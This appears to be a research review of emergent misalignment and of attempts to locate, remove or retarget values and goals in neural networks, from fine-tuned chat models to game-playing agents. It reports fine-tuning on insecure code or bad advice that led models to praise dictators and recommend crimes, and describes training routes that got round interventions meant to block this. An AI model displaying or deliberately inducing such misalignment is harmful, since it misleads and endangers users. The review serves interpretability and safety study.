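Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned chat models on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, with no mention of the flaws in the answers. The models then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked about subjects unrelated to code. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. The broad misalignment largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

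The rate varies greatly between models. Betley and colleagues found a rate of about 50% in the later GPT-4.1 but only 4.7% in an open Qwen coding model with 32 billion weights (cited in Drake and Eberstadt, 2026, *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*).

Most studies have a second language model rate each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold excludes gibberish. Because the questions and judges differ between studies, misalignment rates can be compared only within a study.

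Other researchers soon produced the effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical, risky financial and reckless extreme sports advice. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and others (2025) computed a direction for each fine-tuned model by subtracting its mean activations on aligned answers from its mean activations on misaligned ones. The directions from models trained on different kinds of bad advice had cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Deleting one model's direction from another also reduced misalignment in the second model. Earlier work had similarly found that refusal in chat models depends heavily on a low-dimensional part of their activations.

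There are two main explanations for why training a model on a narrow task changes its behaviour more broadly. One is that the model already represents what sort of person is speaking, because in human writing people who are reckless about one subject tend to be reckless about others. Bad medical advice in the training data is then evidence of a reckless speaker, and the model behaves like one on every subject. The other is that some of the weight changes that help with the narrow task also happen to affect unrelated behaviour.

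### A subspace found before the fine-tuning

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested these explanations on one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and looked for the relevant subspace before any bad fine-tuning.

The model first wrote a response under a neutral system prompt. Nadaf then fed that response back to it twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Since the words were the same, any difference in activations came from the description of the speaker. Nadaf did this separately for code, medicine, finance and sport, and for each domain kept the four dimensions, out of 5,120, that captured most of the difference.

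The four subspaces overlapped substantially, averaging 0.51 on Nadaf's measure, which is 1 when two subspaces coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. Random subspaces of this size would average 4/5,120, or about 0.0008. The four subspaces' shared core had an overlap of only 0.18 with a core built the same way from differences in writing style, so it was mostly something other than style. But the style subspaces overlapped one another even more, at 0.80, so overlap across domains isn't unique to the reckless speaker.

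Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on narrow bad advice while deleting the subspace from the residual stream every time the model ran. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to any of 83 questions, whereas 27.7% of answers were misaligned when the model was fine-tuned without the deletion. Deleting a random subspace with the same number of dimensions left the rate at 27.5%.

Adding the subspace to the activations of the original model, which had not been fine-tuned on bad advice, increased misalignment. As Nadaf increased the strength, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and finally 45.4%, well above the rate in the fine-tuned model. At least 98% of the responses remained coherent. A random vector of the same size produced no misalignment at any strength.

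Nadaf extracted the subspace before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning can't have created it. It may still come from the model's assistant training, as Nadaf didn't examine a version from before that stage. The subspace also partly overlapped with a direction associated with acting as an assistant, so deleting the subspace might have worked by disrupting that role. Nadaf tested this by removing the overlap from the subspace and repeating the experiment, and still got no misaligned answers.

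The evidence from the start of training is more ambiguous. The first training step on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on the same code framed as educational. But a first step on ordinary chat data pushed it further than either did.

Timing also mattered, since misalignment fell by only 36% when Nadaf deleted the subspace from a model that had already learned the bad advice. The experiment doesn't show whether the fine-tuned model has other ways of producing misaligned answers or whether deletion is a weaker intervention at that stage.

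### The same subspace in the weights

The experiments so far changed activations. Nadaf also tried to block the disposition in the weights, by preventing training from making changes along the same subspace in the matrices that write to the residual stream. The misalignment rate was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. The comparison with the activation experiment is imperfect, because that one trained seven kinds of matrix and this one trained only two.

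A hypothetical example shows how a subspace could control a behaviour even though training changes the model elsewhere. Suppose the dinner model has a direction p that represents a reckless speaker, and its later layers recommend undercooked chicken when activity along p is high. An earlier layer writes along a different direction, q, and a layer in between adds twice the activity along q to p, as it did before fine-tuning.

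Fine-tuning on reckless advice then only needs to raise activity along q from 0 to 1, which raises activity along p to 2. If an experimenter blocks weight changes that write directly along p, training still raises activity along q, and activity along p still reaches 2. If the experimenter deletes p from the activations, the later layers never receive the signal. Nadaf similarly suggests that the model reads the disposition from a small subspace but training writes it through other directions, though the study doesn't trace such a route.

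Nadaf also tried three ways of editing the weights after training, and none removed the disposition:

1. Nadaf tried to isolate the standing tendency to behave badly from the ability to portray a bad character, then delete only the tendency. The ability fell at least as much as the tendency did.
2. Nadaf subtracted the part of the fine-tuning's weight change that lay in the reckless-speaker subspace. That part was only 0.3% of the total change, and removing it didn't reduce misalignment.
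3. Nadaf cleared the subspace from the matrices that write to the residual stream, then extracted the reckless-speaker subspace again from the edited model. About 97% of what came back lay inside the subspace that the edit had supposedly cleared.

The re-formation in the third test suggests that the remaining weights still produce the same activations in another way. Nadaf also injected the subspace into the edited model, and its preference for misaligned answers returned to the same strength as in the unedited model. This is weaker evidence about the disposition because the original model, which had no bad tendency, also became misaligned under injection. The test mainly shows that the model can still act like a reckless speaker.

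All three edits translated the activation subspace into weights in the same simple way, and the result matched the direction of misalignment in the weights no better than chance. The changes from fine-tuning were concentrated about a hundredfold in a different set of weight directions, which Nadaf calls the write core. Nobody has tried editing the write core after training. The failures therefore show that this translation doesn't work, but a better one might. Nadaf also judged the edits by the probabilities the model gave to fixed answers rather than by answers the model generated.

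Training can get round some restrictions even when they act on activations. Nadaf cites a method that penalised features associated with misalignment, but the misalignment returned on a second pass through the training data. Another method penalised movement along directions for bad traits, but training used other directions instead. Nadaf's own method, complete deletion, still worked after a second pass.

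### What disappeared with the misalignment

The deletion that prevented broad misalignment also eliminated the behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach. Nadaf found that the rate at which the model gave the narrow bad advice it had been trained on fell from 0.902 to 0.000. The plan allowed a drop of at most 0.05.

This measure isn't independent of the main result, because both depend on the same alignment scores. Anything that makes all the model's answers look more aligned will also make it look worse at giving bad advice. Reckless medical advice may also be one instance of the general disposition, in which case removing the disposition would remove the advice too.

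Another experiment suggests that intervening on a located disposition may also damage useful abilities. Nadaf prevented fine-tuning from writing to the write core, which moved the model's preferences away from misaligned answers 3.6 times as far as the same restriction on random directions. The share of misaligned answers the model wrote barely changed, from 22.6% to 20.9%. But its score for portraying a competent bad character on request fell from 9.31 to 3.50, compared with 9.56 under the random restriction. A model that portrays villains poorly is less useful to a novelist, and perhaps also to someone who wants it to recognise a scam.

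Nadaf didn't test the general abilities of the model trained with the deletion. Its answers were more coherent than before, which is evidence against severe damage, but we can't tell from the experiment whether the model lost a bad disposition or the capacity to represent bad characters at all. On the five grades of localisation, the subspace easily passes the steering test and meets half of the removal test.

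### Three fine-tuned models and three attention heads

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the components that produce the disposition. They fine-tuned three copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on medical, financial and sports advice. They computed a misalignment direction for each copy, again as a difference of means.

They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the original's activations towards the misalignment direction. In each model, they tested 368 heads and listed the five with the largest effect. Three heads appeared in all three lists. If the heads had been chosen at random, the expected number in all three lists would be about 0.001.

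To see whether the heads affected behaviour, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the output of each model's five heads with that of the original model's heads on the same text. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

| Fine-tuned on | Intact | Random heads replaced | Chosen heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 33.5% | 22.9% |
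| Financial advice | 50.7% | 55.3% | 12.5% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 42.6% | 11.1% |

The chosen heads clearly contributed more than random ones, and answers were no less coherent after the replacement. The effect was weakest in the medical model, which kept more than half of its misalignment. Each rate comes from only nine prompts with 16 answers each, so the exact figures could easily change with other prompts.

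The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between fine-tuned models. When Haseeb and Tahir transferred the heads' outputs from one model to another, they restored on average between 59% and 119% of the effect that the receiving model's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers. They tested this on fixed responses rather than newly written ones.

This intervention restores the original model's output for a head instead of shutting the head down, as the ablations for honesty and helpfulness did, so it should do less damage to other functions. But it requires running the original model alongside the fine-tuned one. It also doesn't show that fine-tuning importantly changed the weights of those heads, because a head's output can change when its inputs from earlier layers change. All three models started from the same base model, so the result doesn't show whether other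 architectures would use corresponding heads.

### When the training method or the data changes the result

Drake and Eberstadt found that the same bad data can cause much more broad misalignment under one training method than another. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on insecure code, 3.4% of its answers were misaligned after LoRA, which trains only a small addition to the weights, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight.

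LoRA's rank, which limits how many independent directions of change it can make in each matrix, also mattered. At rank 1, 10.4% of answers were misaligned, but at rank 64 only 1.3% were, even though the higher-rank model produced more insecure code. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a restricted method can't easily build a separate skill for writing insecure code, so it relies on an existing representation of a bad character, while a method with more freedom can learn the narrow skill alone.

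With bad medical advice, however, full fine-tuning produced about 22% misaligned answers. Drake and Eberstadt hypothesize that bad advice is already closer to general misalignment than insecure code is, so learning it leads to misalignment under any training method. They studied only one family of models.

Deleting a direction from the medical model's activations after training reduced misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%. Deleting the corresponding direction from the insecure-code model did not reduce misaligned answers. Drake and Eberstadt corrected for the general skew of activations towards a few dimensions and found a similarity of 0.27 between the directions for code and medicine. The correction lowered the similarity between the directions for finance and sport from 0.57 to 0.04. On this evidence, the disposition is partly shared between datasets and partly specific to each.

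They also tried to transplant the disposition between two versions of the model that shared only their pretraining. A direction extracted from one version raised the rate of misaligned answers in the other to 2.8%, compared with about 1.1% for a random direction. The effect was small, and the experiment transplanted activations, not weights.

Interventions during training gave mixed results. When Drake and Eberstadt trained a model on insecure code, deleting the misalignment direction reduced misaligned answers among coherent prose responses to 2.0%, compared with 5.1% when they deleted a random direction. The model still wrote insecure code 8.0% of the time, compared with 10.4% for the random direction, so the narrow behaviour mostly survived, unlike in Nadaf's experiment. But when they steered a 7-billion-weight model away from the misalignment direction while training it on bad medical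 advice, misaligned answers rose from 24% to 50%. Steering by a fixed amount pushes activations past zero, whereas deletion only sets the component to zero, and training may have compensated for the steering by strengthening the disposition.

The format of the data also affects whether the directions match. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote bad advice as code and insecure code as advice while keeping the content. In every model and dataset they tested, the rewritten data produced less misalignment than the original, 52.5% less on average. In an Olmo model, the similarity was 0.77 between the directions from medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. Deleting the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned.

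Li and colleagues could also predict which prompts would bring out the misalignment. They measured how far each prompt's activations in the original model were from those of the training prompts. Closer prompts led to more evil answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness. So even broad misalignment varies with how similar a situation is to the training data. That fits shard theory somewhat better than it fits a single goal that applies everywhere.

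Nadaf's results should be read with the same caution, because Nadaf's fine-tuning reversed the original finding. Training on insecure code produced 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers, while training on the educational version produced 4.5% to 8.0%.

### Safety subspaces and general ability

A disposition to behave safely might seem more likely to occupy a separate part of the weights, because developers add it in a distinct stage of training. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, using five Llama and Qwen models with one to seven billion weights.

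Researchers subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version, then ranked the directions of this change by size. If safety has its own subspace, the directions with the largest changes are a natural place to look for it. To separate safety from the other effects of alignment training, they also trained copies of the base models only on safe responses.

They then fine-tuned the models on either school mathematics or harmful responses, and measured how much of the resulting weight change Δ lay in the candidate subspace:

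share = |PΔ|² / |Δ|²

P keeps only the part of the change that lies inside the subspace. If the change were (3, 4) and the subspace were the first axis, P would keep 9/25, or 0.36, of the change's squared length. The candidate subspace captured no larger a share of the change from harmful training than of the change from mathematics training, and random subspaces of the same size captured similar shares.

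The directions still differed in how much they affected behaviour. The researchers trained models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful responses, then kept only part of the weight change. The table shows the results for the Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. The harmfulness score runs from 1 (least harmful) to 5 (most harmful).

| Part of the weight change kept | Accuracy in mathematics | Harmfulness |
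|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 1.55 |
| Half of the directions, chosen at random | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| The half with the largest alignment changes | 0.55 | 1.80 |
| All | 0.60 | 2.16 |

Ponkshe and colleagues found that the directions that mattered most for alignment made the model both better at mathematics and more harmful. Removing them reduced both the skill and the harm, so the harm could not be filtered out separately. They conclude that changes along these directions strongly affect the model's behavior in general.

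The pattern is less consistent in larger models. In the Qwen model with seven billion weights, keeping the top quarter of alignment directions raised harmfulness from 1.30 to 1.56, while keeping a random quarter raised it to 1.40. Mathematics accuracy was 0.75 in both cases. Keeping the alignment directions therefore preserved harmful changes somewhat more than keeping random ones, though the differences are small.

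Ponkshe and colleagues also looked for a safety subspace elsewhere in the weights by comparing the main directions in which different kinds of training changed them. Harmful training and alignment training should affect safety in opposite ways, so if a safety subspace exists, the directions of their changes should overlap strongly. But the changes from harmful training overlapped more with those from mathematics training than with those from alignment training. The main directions of the activations for harmful prompts also overlapped with those for mathematics problems, sometimes more than those for two sets of harmful prompts overlapped with each other.

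### How both results can hold

Nadaf found a small subspace with strong control over a disposition, while Ponkshe and colleagues found no subspace devoted to safety. These results conflict less than they seem to, partly because a subspace can control one behaviour and also affect others. Nadaf's subspace controlled broad misalignment, but deleting it also removed the narrow behaviour. Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether some directions affected safety and little else.

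They also measured different things. Most of their experiments concern weights, and Nadaf's interventions on weights also failed. A disposition can pass through a few dimensions of the activations while depending on weights throughout the network, as in the example of the undercooked chicken.

Their activation experiment appears to conflict with Nadaf's, but it compared the directions with the most activity, so it could have missed a small but decisive signal. Suppose harmless requests produce activations of (100, 1) and harmful ones produce (100, −1). Almost all the activity lies along the first axis, so the two kinds of request look nearly identical by this measure, but a later layer that uses only the second axis could still tell them apart perfectly. Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness signal shows that chat models can carry such a distinction. The overlap is therefore weak evidence against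 a small safety-related direction, though it shows that harmful requests don't use a separate region.

The search method may also matter. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, accept that safety is entangled with other concepts in raw activations, but argue that sparse autoencoders can separate it. They chose features whose activity differed between safe and unsafe responses, and started LoRA training from the corresponding directions. The training changed 0.19% of the weights in a nine-billion-weight Gemma model, which reached a safety rate of up to 99.6%, 7.4 percentage points above full fine-tuning.

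This shows that the directions are a good place to start when adding safe behaviour, but not that existing safe behaviour is confined to them. Wang and colleagues also prove that their method can recover a safety subspace almost exactly, but the proof assumes that each relevant concept has its own feature in the autoencoder, which is much of what is in dispute.

Ward and colleagues have had the clearest success at deleting a learned tendency from the weights. They could delete the tendency to cheat because they had chosen in advance where training would put it. Nobody has yet done the same for a disposition that ordinary fine-tuning produced.

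Developers who have the training data can avoid the problem by changing the data and retraining. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) used a direction for a trait such as "evil" to estimate which training examples strengthened it. Removing the highest-ranked examples and retraining substantially lowered the trait in every case they tested. A quicker version, which only measures how active the direction is on each example, took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples instead of about 20 minutes.

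Drake and Eberstadt kept the insecure code in the training data but added an explanation that presented it as a legitimate security exercise. With LoRA, this cut misaligned answers from 4.75% to zero in the instruction-tuned model and from 4.3% to 1.0% in the base model. The model also lost some of the narrow behaviour, writing insecure code less often when tested, but a larger share of its code was coherent.

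## Whether the goal of a trained agent can be found and changed

Researchers looking for recklessness or honesty in a chat model first have to decide what counts as an instance of it. This is much less of a problem with agents that play simple games, because their designers write down the reward and anyone can watch where the agent goes. If trained networks keep a goal in one replaceable part, as Wentworth's proposal to retarget the search requires, these agents should be among the easiest places to find that part.

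### An agent that learned to go right

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels that always had the coin at the far right, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

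Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues something other than what its designers rewarded. During training, "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same behaviour, as did seeking doors and seeking red things in Hubinger and colleagues' maze.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. *CoinRun* (2023) reported a retest in which the trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a simple policy that only cycled through three kinds of rightward move collected it in 55.50%.

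To say that such an agent has the wrong goal, and not merely a bad habit, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of its path τ through a level. One treats it as an agent pursuing some reward R. The other treats it as a device that follows a fixed policy d for no purpose:

p_agent(τ) = sum over R of p(τ | R) × η(R)

p_device(τ) = sum over d of p(τ | d) × η(d)

Here η is how plausible each reward or policy was beforehand. An agent has misgeneralised if it earns little reward in the new setting and its paths are more probable on average under the agent explanation.

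Suppose "go right" and "get the coin" are equally plausible beforehand, and an agent runs past the coin to the wall. An agent that wanted to go right would take that path with probability 0.6, and one that wanted the coin would take it with probability 0.02. The agent explanation therefore gives the path a probability of 0.31, the average of the two. If the device explanation gives it 0.01, the agent explanation fits the path better, and "go right" accounts for 0.30 of the 0.31. The calculation depends on the values of η, which are normative assumptions of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable.

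The agents also had two outputs, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward. In CoinRun, the actor learned to move right, while the critic learned to value a location. So a "goal" found in the critic would differ from the actor's.

More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeats the experiment, agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of each level could find it anywhere. But the designers could add the right variety only because they knew which two goals to tell apart. When designers don't know this, reading or replacing the goal inside the network would be much more useful.

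### Eleven channels that track the cheese

Langosco and colleagues also trained networks to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. Alex Turner, one of the two originators of shard theory, and several others studied the internals of one of these networks. They described their work in a blog post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), and Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) published a paper with the same title.

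The network has 3.5 million weights. In training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 block of squares at the top right. In the tests, the cheese could be anywhere. The mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

To find out what determined the choice, Mini and colleagues used about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some square. From three distances, they could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. One of these, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, mattered even after they accounted for the number of steps, which is all an efficient planner would consider. The mouse was drawn more strongly to cheese that was close in a straight line, although the network sees the whole maze at once. Turner's team had predicted this from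 shard theory.

The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations laid out like a map of the maze. The researchers looked at these maps and found 11 channels with high values where the cheese was. They then replaced the values in those channels with the values from another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mainly the cheese's location, along with a little other information.

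Mini and colleagues then set a single activation in one of these channels, out of 32,768 in the layer, to a high value. The mouse often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

The edits gave only partial control over where the mouse went. To measure this, the researchers removed the cheese, aimed the edit at each square in turn, and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves on the direct path to that square. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, this mean averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.695 per move, the mouse would follow a ten-step path without a mistake only about 2.6% of the time, though it could still arrive after a wrong turn. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese that the researchers didn't find.

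Retargeting also worked best near the route to the top-right corner. In the comments on the blog post, a team member guessed that edits would bring the mouse to the top left of the largest mazes about half the time and to the bottom right about 14% of the time.

### A goal or a belief

A commenter asked why the team described one of these channels as part of the mouse's motivation when it might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. Similarly, if a navigation system is set to drive to the nearest bakery, moving the bakery on its map will send the car somewhere new, but the system is still set to drive to bakeries.

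Several results fit the reading that the edit changed the mouse's belief about where the cheese was. The edited mouse sometimes ignored the location the researchers had chosen, just as the unedited mouse sometimes ignored real cheese. When the researchers copied in activations from a maze with cheese far from the top right, the mouse tended to ignore that cheese's location too. So the edit moved the apparent cheese without changing how much the mouse's behaviour depended on it.

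The team's other main edit, the "cheese vector", raises the same question. They computed it by subtracting the network's activations in a maze without cheese from its activations in the same maze with cheese, with the mouse at its starting square both times. Subtracting this vector from the activations throughout the maze made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Grietzer suggested that subtracting the vector hid the cheese from the network. Adding it would then do nothing, because the network could already detect the cheese. This would also explain why a vector from one maze worked in another only when the cheese was in the same place or nearby.

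Other results fit it less well. Subtracting the cheese vector often made the mouse behave exactly as if there were no cheese, but not always. Editing one channel could draw the mouse to many parts of the maze, while editing another worked only in certain areas. The team took this as a sign that each channel feeds a slightly different cheese-seeking computation.

One team member also argued that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for whatever part of the computation pulls the mouse towards a place that normally contains cheese. On this view, changing the place is one way to change the motivation, since any motivation will look like ordinary calculation when examined closely. The commenter accepted that motivations reduce to simple operations but doubted that editing beliefs would give dependable control over a more capable agent. If an agent makes complicated plans, the commenter argued,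 no simple change to its picture of the world will reliably make it, for example, put red balls in a blue basket. The team member agreed and said that retargeting a highly capable AI wasn't the main purpose of the work.

Both sides accept that editing these channels controls where the mouse goes but is not a general way to choose what it pursues. Nobody made the mouse collect gems or avoid cheese this way. On the five grades of localisation, the channels pass the steering test but not the replacement test.

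### Plans in a box-pushing game

Wentworth's argument concerns networks that plan, and the maze network may not, so Sokoban is a better test. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid, and a box pushed into the wrong corner can make the level unsolvable, so good play requires looking ahead.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent network that plays Sokoban with no built-in planner or model of the game. The network updates its internal state three times before each move. The researchers trained probes to predict whether the agent would later push a box off each square, and in which direction. Other probes predicted whether the agent would step onto each square, and from which side.

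Even a probe with 160 parameters that read activations at a single square did much better than a similar probe that read the board itself. Its combined predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network seemed to extend these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes replaced a route that turned out to be blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five moves, the routes became more accurate.

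They then tested whether changing a plan changes what the agent does. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. At each square on the short route, they added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations, and at the start of the long route they added the direction for the move that begins it. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table compares directions from trained probes with random directions of similar size.

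| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way, trained | Agent walks the long way, random | Box goes the long way, trained | Box goes the long way, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results for the random directions varied widely between sets, with standard deviations of up to 38 points, but the trained directions were far more successful in nearly every comparison. The weakest result was for moving a box by editing the first layer. Bush and colleagues' examples also suggest that the network formed a new plan after the edit and carried it out.

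*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) studied a similar network and found that its plan predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead. At the start of a level, the agent sometimes paced in circles, which gave the network more time to compute before it made an irreversible move. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues found the channels that hold the plan. High activation at a square in one of these channels means that the agent will push a box on that square in the channel's direction. The connections between channels encode how each move changes a box's position, and they extend routes step by step from both ends.

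These studies are good evidence for half of Wentworth's premise about search, because ordinary training produced a planning process that nobody designed. They don't show that the process has a replaceable goal. After every successful edit, the agent still put boxes on targets, but by a worse route. Sokoban never rewards anything else, so training didn't favor a network that keeps its goal as a separate input, which is the situation Shah worried about.

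### Searching for goals in a game with many

The blog post *Searching for Goals* describes a more direct test, inspired by Wentworth's proposal. Researchers trained an agent to play Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft that rewards a series of increasingly difficult achievements. The agent has to gather materials, make tools, fight monsters and stay alive. The researchers hoped that having so many subgoals would encourage it to develop planning that could serve different goals. The agent was a transformer with about five million weights, trained for a billion steps.

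The researchers first looked for goals in the agent's activations. Linear probes could predict with high accuracy which subgoal the agent was pursuing, but so could probes that used only the raw observation, since a player's surroundings and inventory usually make the next sensible step obvious. Adding the probes' directions to the activations didn't make the agent pursue other goals. They concluded that the agent doesn't appear to represent explicit goals. The probe result alone wouldn't justify this, because a network can represent something that is also obvious from its input, but together with the failed steering it makes a separate goal representation less likely.

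They had more success with the weights. They fine-tuned copies of the agent for 50 million steps on changed rewards, for example rewarding only killing cows, while penalizing changes to the weights. They then copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the five million weights was enough to make the original earn about as much under the new reward as the fine-tuned copy. The results are average returns on a scale set by the original agent, so they don't give the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

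This passes a version of the transplant test, between two agents with the same parent. But each goal needed a new round of training, and the weights that mattered were specific to particular goals. The researchers found no common set of weights that someone could adjust to give the agent any goal. Most of the new rewards were for things the agent already did, because the ordinary game rewards them the first time. The transplanted weights may therefore have strengthened an existing tendency, much as a shard theorist would expect. The penalty on weight changes probably also helped keep the number of necessary changes small.

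The researchers conclude that the agent has goal-conditioned reflexes that can be at least partly retargeted, but no long-range reasoning that someone could aim at a new goal. They call the evidence from the weights inconclusive. An engineer could use this method to make the agent hunt more cows, but could not give it an arbitrary new objective and expect it to work out a plan.

### A language model in a grid world

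A language model is a different kind of agent because it can receive its goal in words. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B move through grids towards a goal square. The prompt showed the whole grid as text, and the model chose one move at a time.

Behaviour alone gave mixed evidence. The model made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls, but reflecting or rotating a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with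 progress in games, and that the instruction in the prompt didn't fully override this. Similarly, in another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, agents that had learned to open chests with scarce keys kept collecting keys even when there were more than enough.

A model may make a wrong move because it isn't pursuing the goal or because it has misread the grid. To tell these apart, Arghal and colleagues trained a small neural network to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations before the model began to reason. This probe identified about 70% of squares correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe in one setting. The neural network probe usually placed the model and the goal within two steps of their true positions but often missed walls.

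They then worked out the best moves on each reconstructed grid. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal there. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the reconstructed one, which suggests that many of the mistakes came from false beliefs about the grid. The 57.9% figure is probably somewhat inflated, because two of the four possible moves are often optimal in an open grid, so some wrong moves would count as right by chance even on an inaccurate map. The model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one.

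After the model reasoned, the probes' accuracy in reconstructing the grid fell from 75% to 60%, but their accuracy in predicting its next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. Guessing the next move would score 25%. The probes predicted five or more moves in a row better before reasoning, though still poorly. At that stage they got the next five moves right 7.3% of the time, against about 0.1% by chance.

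Changing the model's behaviour was much harder than reading its activations. The researchers copied in activations from a prompt that placed the model or the goal square somewhere else. This affected the model's moves only when they did it at every layer at once, and only at the tokens describing the grid or the token just before the move. Changing one layer at the tokens where the probes worked had no effect. Even a successful edit would have changed the model's belief about where the goal square was rather than its goal, since the instruction to reach the square stayed in the prompt.

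### What carries over to language models

Chat models serve a much wider range of requests than game agents, so a goal input would be more useful to them. *Searching for Goals* also raises the possibility that a model trained on vast amounts of text has already learned goals about anything an engineer would want to aim it at. The failure to find a general goal input in Craftax is therefore only weak evidence about language models.

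These successes may not carry over to language models either. Mini and colleagues could find the cheese channels by eye because a convolutional network keeps its activations in the shape of a map. A language model's residual stream has no such layout, and GPT-OSS-20B seems to store even a simple grid in a form that a linear probe decodes poorly. Editing one layer also wouldn't reach any planning that a reasoning model does in its text.

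Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who worked on the Sokoban studies, said on the podcast AXRP (2025) that he wants to understand how small models represent long-term goals and turn them into actions, then look for similar mechanisms in larger models and eventually in the most capable ones. So far, studies of small models have shown how training can produce planning, and how easily researchers can mistake a change in a model's beliefs for a change in its goal.

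## Which experiments would tell the views apart

A single result rarely decides between the three positions. If steering makes the dinner model recommend lentils, supporters of one position can say that a value changed, and supporters of another can say that steering slightly shifted one influence among many. Experiments can distinguish the positions only if supporters of each commit to predictions in advance. The table lists these predictions for five tests. Its last column applies to networks that have a value module, because people who want to build such modules make no claim about what ordinary training produces.

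| Test | Values are a separable part | Values are spread out | Values have a built-in module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective removal | The tendency ends everywhere and abilities stay | The tendency ends in some situations only, or abilities go with it | Removing the module is clean, but the rest of the network may have tendencies of its own |
| Transplant | A model with the same parent gains the value | Little carries over unless most of the weights do | The module works only where the new network represents things in the same way |
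| Re-forming under further training | The value returns no faster than a new one would form | It returns quickly from what remains | It stays away unless training also rewards the rest of the network for it |
| Replacement | The model pursues the new value with its old skill | Skill falls, or the old value keeps showing through | The model follows the new module, except where old habits bypass it |
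| Conduct in unlike situations | The state of the part predicts it | Predictions fail as situations grow less similar | The module's score predicts it where the module reads the situation correctly |

The middle column describes shard theory and similar views. Someone who thinks a desire is just a pattern of behavior could accept any of these results.

Removing a part of the network separates the first two positions less well than it seems to, because a shard can have a location too. The experiment also has to test whether the tendency disappears in situations unlike those used to find the part. Successful replacement would be the hardest result to explain under the second position, because a collection of separate habits has no single setting to change.

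Transplants need care because moving an activation doesn't necessarily move a tendency. Drake and Eberstadt found that adding a misalignment direction while a model ran could produce misaligned answers, but steering a model towards the same direction during training didn't instil the tendency.

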